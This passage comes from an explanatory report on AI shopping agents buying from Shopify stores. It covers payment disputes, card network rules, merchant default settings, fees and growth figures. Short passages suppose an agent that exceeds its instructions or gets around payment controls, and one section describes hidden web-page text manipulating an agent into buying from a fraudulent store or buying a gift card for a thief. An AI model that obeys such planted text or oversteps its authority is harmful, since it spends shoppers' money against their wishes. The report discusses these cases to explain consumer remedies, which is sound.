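With a debit card, the shopper will probably lose the dispute. The agent had no actual authority to buy poles, but the exclusion for access devices applies even when someone exceeds their authority. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, reaches the same conclusion about an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. Both firms expect the bank to treat the payment as authorized, but FBT Gibbons calls this a gap in consumer protection, while Goodwin regards the division of risk between customers and banks as largely settled.

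With a credit card, the shopper has a somewhat better argument because Regulation Z doesn't have the same exclusion, but apparent authority is still a serious obstacle. Using the poles would also make it hard for the shopper to claim to have received no benefit.

Even if the shopper won, the statute would guarantee only $10 of the $60 because of the $50 limit, though many issuers would refund the full price.

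The shopper would have a much stronger case if the payment setting had been off, or if a Shop MCP purchase had gone through without the required confirmation, because the shopper would not have given permission to pay. It would then be necessary to find out how the agent got around the controls.

In the EU and Britain, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider. Consent can cover a series of payments, so a bank could argue that the budget covered the poles. But the provider has to prove that the customer authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove consent. The shopper can avoid this argument by withdrawing from the purchase within 14 days.

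Whoever wins the payment dispute, the shopper might still have a claim against the agent's maker because the agent exceeded its instructions. For $60, asking the maker for a refund is more realistic than suing.

### What card networks and regulators have decided

Visa added rules for purchases by agents in April 2026. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, from TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If Shop processed the payment through Visa's agent program, the trekking poles would probably count as the shopper's purchase under that rule.

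According to Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that provide agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. A company that follows these rules can still face a customer's claim that its agent exceeded its authority.

TinyFish reports that companies must keep order confirmations for 120 days. That is long enough for many US disputes, but a cardholder in the EU or Britain can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, and by then the company may have deleted the record. The confirmation also shows only what the agent bought, so the shopper needs the chat to show what they asked for.

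FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, although Mastercard has products for agent payments. Neither network has published a dispute category for an agent that misunderstood its instructions, so banks have to fit these cases into existing categories such as fraud or goods not received.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must have authorized the agent, and the agent must be registered and send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. With that record, American Express could see, for example, that the shopper asked for socks and the agent bought poles. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* said the list of registered agents and the detailed terms were coming soon. Cardholders should check whether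 the protection has started and covers their agent before relying on it.

Regulators have done less to settle who pays for a wrong order. In August 2025, the CFPB began reconsidering who may access consumers' financial data on their behalf, but FBT Gibbons notes that this wouldn't decide who pays for an agent's unwanted purchase. Chargeflow (2026) found in November that no law in force in the US, EU or UK was written for purchases by agents. It expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first. Until then, shoppers depend on general consumer law and the card networks' private rules.

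### A manipulated agent buys from a fraudulent store

If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to buy boots from a fake store, the shopper should contact the card issuer first, because the people running the store have no intention of helping. The shopper should also disconnect the agent and, if the store runs on Shopify's software, report it to Shopify.

The shopper may not need to prove the manipulation. If the store sends nothing or sends counterfeits, a credit card holder can report that the goods didn't arrive or weren't what the store promised. This is usually a better claim than "unauthorized", especially if the shopper approved the order. In that case, calling the order unauthorized would be untrue, and the approval record could lose the shopper the dispute.

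Screenshots of the listing, the order confirmation and any messages from the store help in a dispute. If the boots seem counterfeit, the shopper can ask the real brand to confirm it in writing. The agent's log is worth saving too, but a bank can verify a missing delivery more easily than it can judge whether a language model followed a hidden instruction.

If the chargeback succeeds, the fraudulent store should bear the loss. If its operators have already emptied their account, the store's payment processor will probably bear it instead. A British shopper who bought the boots by credit card for £110 could also claim from the card issuer, provided the link between the card and the store was direct enough. A single-use card from another company might complicate that claim.

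The shopper is in a weaker position if the manipulated agent buys a gift card from an honest store and sends it to a thief. The store delivered what the agent ordered, so the shopper can't claim that nothing arrived. They have to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, which raises the same difficulties as it did for the trekking poles. That argument is much stronger if a thief steals the agent's payment token and uses it to place the order, because Regulation E's commentary covers access devices that someone obtains by fraud or robbery.

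These remedies also depend on the agent having paid by card. Some agents can pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons warns that x402, a system for such payments, gives consumers no right to a chargeback. It is safer not to pay unfamiliar stores this way.

### The goods never arrive

If a genuine store ships the boots and they don't arrive, the shopper should first check the delivery address on the confirmation. The agent may have used an old default address from the shopper's wallet. If so, the store shipped to the address the agent gave it, and the shopper may have to bear the loss unless the carrier can recover the parcel.

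If an order doesn't arrive and the address is right, the shopper should contact the store, which can ask the carrier to investigate. The main evidence is the order confirmation, the promised delivery date and the tracking record. If tracking shows a delivery, the shopper can ask for the carrier's photo or the location where the driver recorded the delivery.

A US store must generally ship within the time it promised, or within 30 days if it gave no date. If it can't, it must let the customer accept the delay or cancel for a refund. In the EU and Britain, the store must normally deliver within 30 days unless it and the customer agreed otherwise, and it is usually responsible for loss or damage until the customer receives the goods.

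If the store won't refund a shopper who paid by credit card, the shopper can report a billing error, and the store will probably bear the loss, even if an agent placed the order. With a preorder, the 60-day deadline for reporting the error may pass before the delivery is late, for example if the store charges the card in January for boots promised in April. The card network may allow more time, but the shopper should ask the issuer early.

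A shopper who pays with a single-use card may not know which company to ask about a problem with an order, because Shopify has not explained who handles disputes or how refunds reach the shopper after the card stops working. Until it does, an ordinary credit card is safer for expensive goods from stores outside Shopify.

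## What merchants control and what agents' orders bring them

The store that sells the $140 boots may never have decided to sell through AI agents, because Shopify added the store's products to the Catalog automatically. Other default settings determine which assistants can show the boots and whether a shopper can pay without visiting the store. The merchant can change some but not all of these settings.

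### What Shopify turns on by default

Merchants manage AI channels in a part of the Shopify admin called Agentic Storefronts. When Shopify (2025) introduced this feature in December 2025, the company said merchants could switch each AI platform on or off and choose whether shoppers pay in the chat or at the online store. Chief executive Tobi Lütke said the aim was to make every store "agent-ready by default".

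Some merchants noticed that the ChatGPT storefront was on by default before they found the controls for it. In March 2026 Sellsletter (2026), a digest of seller forums, quoted an unnamed seller who had found it enabled "with no way to turn it off". The storefront may have been enabled for some stores before they had the controls to refuse it, since *Agentic Commerce on Shopify*, a guide from the e-commerce agency CQL, told merchants who couldn't see the controls that Shopify was still rolling them out.

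The most important setting now is "Allow Shopify to manage for me". According to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*, it is on by default and activates every supported channel, along with direct checkout (payment inside the assistant) where a channel offers it. It also enrolls the store in channels Shopify adds later. Manic's *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (2026) reported on 2 October that the setting had shared eligible stores' products with Meta on the day Meta's channel launched. A merchant who was content to appear in ChatGPT had therefore joined Meta's channel without separately deciding to.

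The merchant can decide channel by channel by opening "Agentic" under "Sales channels" and turning the setting off. Showing products and accepting direct checkout are separate choices, so the boot store could let an assistant recommend its boots but require customers to pay on the store's own site.

| Decision | What the merchant can do |
|---|---|
| Being in Shopify Catalog | Nothing, if the store and its products qualify |
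| Which AI channels show the products | Turn off the default and choose channels one by one |
| Joining future channels | Turn off the same default |
| Payment inside an assistant | Allow or refuse it, where the channel supports it |
| Checkout tools for browser agents | No documented way to turn them off |
| Ranking and wording of recommendations | Improve the product data, but not set the result |

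Google's and Meta's assistants can also get products through the Google and Meta sales channels that many merchants already use. A merchant who wants to keep products away from these assistants should check those channels as well.

It's less clear how a merchant would refuse agents that use Shop MCP. Shopify lists the Shop app among its AI channels, but it hasn't said whether a store can stay in the app while keeping its products from agents that connect through Shop.

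Merchants have even less say over the WebMCP checkout tools. News Wire quoted Shopify's statement that the tools don't "require merchant configuration", so merchants had nothing to approve. A merchant might reasonably want an off switch, for example while fixing an app that agents keep mishandling, but it might achieve little because an agent in the shopper's browser could still click through the page as a person would.

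### Product data and policies

A merchant can't set its rank but can supply the information that agents search and read. According to CQL, this includes product titles, descriptions, categories and metafields, which are extra fields for details such as material or sole type. If the boots have a waterproof lining, the merchant should put "waterproof" in the listing, because agents can't filter for waterproofing.

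Merchants can also write separate titles and descriptions for AI channels without changing their websites. A shorter, more factual description may suit an agent better than the marketing copy on the product page, but the two versions have to agree. If the AI version calls a pair of boots waterproof and the website calls them water-resistant, a shopper may notice the difference before buying, or miss it and later return the boots or dispute the payment.

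Merchants can use Shopify's Knowledge Base app for questions about the store itself, entering policies, common questions and guidance on the brand's tone. The return policy is especially important because Shopify suggests that shoppers tell their agents to avoid stores that don't accept returns. An agent following that instruction could skip a store that accepts returns but explains its policy badly.

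In May 2026 Shopify added an admin page that shows merchants their sales performance by AI channel, the queries their store ranks for and recommendations for improving their data, according to *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026). If a merchant's boots appear for "winter boots" but never for "waterproof hiking boots", the merchant knows which listing to work on.

### Testing whether an agent can finish an order

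A store with excellent listings can still lose the order at the last step. News Wire warns that newsletter pop-ups, spin-to-win discount wheels and age checks can leave a browser agent stuck, because stores designed them to interrupt people. Bot defenses can also block agents that the merchant wants, as Walmart found with Muse.

A merchant can look for these problems with a few test purchases:

1. Turn on Chrome's WebMCP testing flag, open the store and see which tools it offers. This step may need a developer.
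2. Have a browser agent buy a cheap product, starting from the product page, and note where it stops or asks for help.
3. Connect an assistant to Shop MCP and ask for the same product by name. Compare the price, options and return policy it reports with those on the website.
4. Prepare a checkout for an awkward order, such as one with a delivery date, a gift message or an unusual shipping method.
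5. Complete one order, find it in the admin, check its channel label and contents, and refund it.

It's worth running the browser test on an ordinary home connection, because a store's security software may trust the office network and let through an agent that it would block on a customer's network.

A test can also fail for reasons outside the store. Vaizle noticed that Shopify said shoppers could already pay with Shop Pay in the Muse app, while Meta's launch announcement listed the feature as coming soon. A merchant who saw no Muse orders in the first week may therefore have had nothing to fix.

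### How the order and the customer appear

The merchant's admin labels each order from an AI channel with the channel it came from. Merchants have to get their reports there because OpenAI's support staff can't manage a store's settings, catalog or order reports, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

The store remains the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and handles refunds and payment disputes. It receives the details it needs to fill the order, including the items, the delivery address and an email address or phone number. Shopify describes this as "full ownership of the customer relationship", but having an email address doesn't give the store permission to send promotions. The agent's platform can record whether the shopper agreed to marketing, and the store should check that record before adding anyone to its mailing list.

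The merchant learns less about how the shopper decided. On its own site, it can see a shopper compare three pairs and read the sizing guide. When the comparison happens in an assistant, the merchant sees the order and some overall search trends. Zectox, a developer's blog, advises stores to review the direct checkout setting if they rely on custom pixels (code that records what shoppers do on a page), custom checkout sections or advanced delivery options, because these may not carry over.

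The channel label is also an imperfect measure of extra sales. If a regular customer who was going to buy the boots anyway asks an assistant to order them, Shopify credits the AI channel with a sale the store would have made without it. Conversely, if a shopper discovers the boots in ChatGPT and types the store's address into a browser two days later, the label may not show the assistant's part in the sale. A merchant could measure how much an AI channel adds by turning it off for a few weeks and comparing total sales, though a small store would struggle to tell the effect from ordinary variation.

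### What merchants pay

Merchants on Shopify pay their usual plan and payment costs on an agent's order, and some channels may add a fee. The e-commerce agency Aeolidia reported that Shopify's announcement email mentioned possible fees after a trial period. Early in 2026, the figure circulating among merchants was 4% for purchases completed inside ChatGPT, which would be $5.60 on the boots. According to Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT*, updated in September, ChatGPT now sends shoppers to the store's own checkout, while Google's assistants, Microsoft Copilot and Meta can take payment in the channel. A fee on in-chat purchases would therefore no longer apply to ordinary ChatGPT referrals.

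Merchants that don't use Shopify's store software can be in very different positions:

| How the order reaches the merchant | What it may cost |
|---|---|
| Shopify store, shopper pays at the store's checkout | Usual plan and payment costs |
| Shopify store, shopper pays inside an assistant | The same, plus any fee in the channel's terms |
| Shopify store, paid promotion through Shop Campaigns | The same, plus the commission the merchant offers |
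| Other software, products listed through Shopify's Agentic plan | The plan's charges, on top of the merchant's existing store costs |
| Other software, agent pays with a single-use card | The retailer's normal card processing costs |

A brand considering the Agentic plan should find out whether the plan charges for listing, for each sale, or both. A charge per sale is less risky while agents send few orders.

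Shopify merchants can read each channel's terms in the admin. Those who leave "Allow Shopify to manage for me" on have good reason to reread the terms from time to time, because a free trial they didn't choose to start may end.

### Whether small merchants get found on merit

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, argues that AI agents give smaller brands a better chance. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents "reward specificity" and that quality matters more than the quantity of products. A small company that makes one excellent wide-fitting waterproof boot might never reach the first page of results for "boots", but that boot could be the best match for a shopper who asks for those features.

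Shopify supports this by reporting that 74% of purchases attributed to AI in the third quarter of 2026 came from outside its top 100 product categories. That suggests people use assistants to find unusual products. However, the figure measures categories rather than merchants, and a large retailer can sell unusual products too. Ehsan's report also doesn't give the equivalent share for ordinary orders. If 70% of those also came from outside the top 100, agents would have made little difference.

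In the mock-store experiments, page position and a randomly assigned label swayed the agents' choices, so an agent can overlook the better product. A small merchant may still do better with an agent than in a market where large brands buy most of the advertising.

Shoppers may also tell their agents to go to a large marketplace. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Would Send AI Agents to Marketplaces Over Brand Sites* (2026) reports that 40% of consumers would do so even if price and shipping were identical. Another PYMNTS survey report, *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026), found that Amazon received more than half of AI-assisted purchases. Many of those shoppers presumably asked an assistant for advice and then bought from Amazon themselves, since Amazon blocks outside agents.

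The best evidence for Finkelstein's view is the share of first-time buyers among AI orders, which was about twice that of other online channels over the Black Friday weekend, according to Shopify Japan's announcement in Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026). This fits the claim that assistants introduce people to stores they didn't know. It could also mean that regular customers go straight to stores they like instead of using an assistant.

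### Lost visits and smaller baskets

When an agent buys a pair of boots, the shopper may never see the store's photographs, its story or the socks it suggests at checkout. Zectox points out that shoppers now discover products in the conversation with the agent, and that some checkouts don't use the store's design. A browser agent may still encounter a panel of suggested extras, but it has no reason to add them if its instructions are to buy boots.

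How much this costs the store depends on whether the agent brings new customers or only diverts existing ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who buy the boots on the website add socks, and the store makes $42 on each pair of boots and $10 on each pair of socks. If all 100 switch to agents and none buy socks, the store loses $200. Five new customers who buy only boots would make up for that by bringing in $210.

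A 4% channel fee would change the result much more. The store would also lose $5.60 on each of the 100 diverted orders, bringing its total loss to $760. Each new order would bring in $36.40, so the store would need 21 new customers to come out ahead. The margins are invented, but a merchant can use its own to decide whether a channel that charges a fee is worth keeping.

Shopify responds to the loss of visits by letting merchants have shoppers pay at the merchant's own store. This keeps the brand's checkout but gives up some of the convenience that is supposed to increase sales. Shopify hasn't said how many shoppers drop out when they have to leave the conversation to pay, so merchants can't tell whether the sales saved by letting shoppers pay there would be worth more than the extra purchases lost. A store that sells one expensive product at a time probably gains more from quick payment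 than one that depends on people browsing and buying several items.

### Depending on Shopify's ranking and defaults

A merchant that gets many orders from agents also becomes more dependent on Shopify, which ranks the Catalog, writes some of the product data and decides when a new channel opens. Aeolidia hopes that inclusion in the Catalog will never become "pay to play", as happened on other platforms that gave businesses free exposure and later charged for it. Manic's report on the Meta channel shows how far-reaching one default can be. Even eCommerce Fastlane's *Your Shopify Store Is Already Inside ChatGPT*, which encourages merchants to take part, describes Shopify as trying to become the layer between every merchant and every AI agent.

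Shopify and its supporters reply that merchants would otherwise have to deal with each AI company separately. Vanessa Lee, Shopify's vice president of product, argues that new shopping experiences appear every few weeks and that Shopify can make sure its merchants are in them. This helps a store with three employees, which can't build its own connections to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Muse. Aeolidia also thinks Shopify gives merchants more influence over how they appear than Amazon did, and expects a store's own website to remain the main place people buy.

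Refusing to take part is also risky. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how much access to give agents. Ehsan lists eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's among the companies that limit or block them, and expects such restrictions to make Shopify's open stores more useful to agent developers. If that happens, a boot store that stays out would leave agents' orders to its competitors. Waiting is less risky for a large retailer with loyal customers than for a new brand, which has fewer other ways to reach shoppers.

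It seems sensible for most small stores to stay visible in AI channels, since being listed costs little, but to turn off automatic management. The merchant can then consider direct checkout and each new channel separately, though someone has to remember to check for new ones.

### How fast AI orders have grown

Shopify has reported rapid growth in AI-referred visits, in which people reach a store from an assistant or AI search, and in AI-attributed orders, which are purchases Shopify credits to those sources.

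| Period | Visits | Orders | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter 2025 results | 7 times | 11 times | January 2025 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Nearly 13 times | First quarter of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.6 times | 3.3 times | Third quarter of 2025 |
| 27–30 November 2026 | 5.8 times | 6.6 times | Same weekend in 2025 |

The 2025 figures come from PYMNTS's *Shopify President*, and the first-quarter 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level* (2026). Ehsan quotes the third-quarter figures from Finkelstein's earnings call, and the holiday weekend figures come from Media Innovation. Cole's *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (2026) prints the weekend's 6.6 and 5.8 as percentages, apparently by mistake.

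The first row isn't comparable with the others because it measures growth since January rather than over a full year. The drop from 13 times to 3.3 times doesn't mean that orders fell, because AI shopping grew quickly during 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 is measured against a larger base. The rise to 6.6 times in late November is harder to explain. Meta had launched Muse and Shopify had opened Shop MCP in the meantime, but people may also use assistants more when they are looking for discounts.

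None of these multiples shows how large AI shopping is. Rijo (2026), in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*, notes that Shopify called the starting point small and didn't quantify it. Merchants sold $92.0 billion through Shopify in the third quarter of 2025 and $119.1 billion a year later. If the value of AI orders grew 3.3 times, like their number, the result would depend almost entirely on the missing figure:

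| AI share of sales in Q3 2025 (assumed) | AI sales in Q3 2026 | AI share in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About $30 million | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | About $300 million | 0.25% |
| 1% | About $3 billion | 2.5% |

All three rows match what Shopify announced, but they have very different consequences for a merchant. A store with 10,000 orders a year could expect about three from AI at 0.03% and 250 at 2.5%. At the lower rate, rewriting its listings for agents would hardly justify an afternoon's work.

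Outside estimates also vary. Ehsan cites the consulting firm Bain, which puts purchases by agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. An agent's average order would therefore be about half the value of the average online order, perhaps because people trust agents with cheap purchases first. In *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), EMARKETER forecasts that AI-driven commerce will reach roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026 and 15% by 2030. The two estimates cover different regions, and "AI-driven" presumably includes many sales in which an assistant helped but a person paid.

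### Referred shoppers and buying agents

When an assistant sends someone to a store, the merchant gets a visit, which may or may not lead to a sale. But an agent that works through Shopify's servers can place an order without anyone visiting the store. A merchant who watches only website traffic could conclude that AI brings in no sales, even as orders arrive in the admin.

Google Analytics now has a separate channel for visits from assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the agency Ontap Group. A merchant could compare that channel with the AI orders in Shopify's admin to estimate roughly how many orders came without a visit. Browser agents make this comparison less reliable, because they load the store's pages and may look like ordinary customers.

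The difference also affects claims about conversion, the share of visits that end in a purchase. Shopify's orders grew faster than its visits in every period in the table. Dividing the multiple for orders by the multiple for visits suggests that orders per AI visit rose by about 60% in the first quarter of 2026, 27% in the third and 14% over the holiday weekend. But orders placed inside an assistant don't add a visit, so part of the increase may not come from visitors becoming more willing to buy.

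Yotpo, which Cole cites, says shoppers who arrive from AI results are about 31% more likely to buy than those from other kinds of search. If 2% of ordinary search visitors bought something, about 2.6% of visitors from AI results would. This is plausible, because someone who has already compared five pairs of boots with an assistant is closer to buying than someone who has just typed "boots". It doesn't show that the assistant persuaded anyone, since people who are ready to buy may be more likely to follow its link. The data comes from outside Shopify, but Yotpo has a commercial interest in it, because it sells marketing tools to online stores and published the figure in a guide to AI visibility.

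Other companies' holiday figures vary widely. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reports that shopping-agent traffic on the commercetools platform quadrupled from the previous month, mainly because of personal agents. Some of that increase was seasonal, since shopping of all kinds rises in late November. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) relays a Salesforce estimate that AI traffic in the United States grew by 67%, much less than the increase of more than 750% that Yotpo reported for e-commerce sites. The companies track different stores and may count different things as AI traffic.

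The Agile Brand Guide also cites a finding by Forter, a fraud prevention company, that Muse placed 53% of AI agents' orders. Forter's data presumably covers only the stores it protects. If the share is similar elsewhere, much of the autumn's growth in agent purchases may have come from Meta's large partnership with Shopify rather than from the many smaller agents that Shop MCP was meant to admit.

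Shopify doesn't appear to have published a count of orders, shoppers or sales for Shop MCP. The closest figure is Finkelstein's statement on Black Friday that sales through AI agents in the Shop app were about 3.3 times the year-earlier level, but he again gave no dollar amount. Shop MCP couldn't handle purchases in November 2025, so the earlier sales must have come through another route, and the newer total may include sales through that route too.
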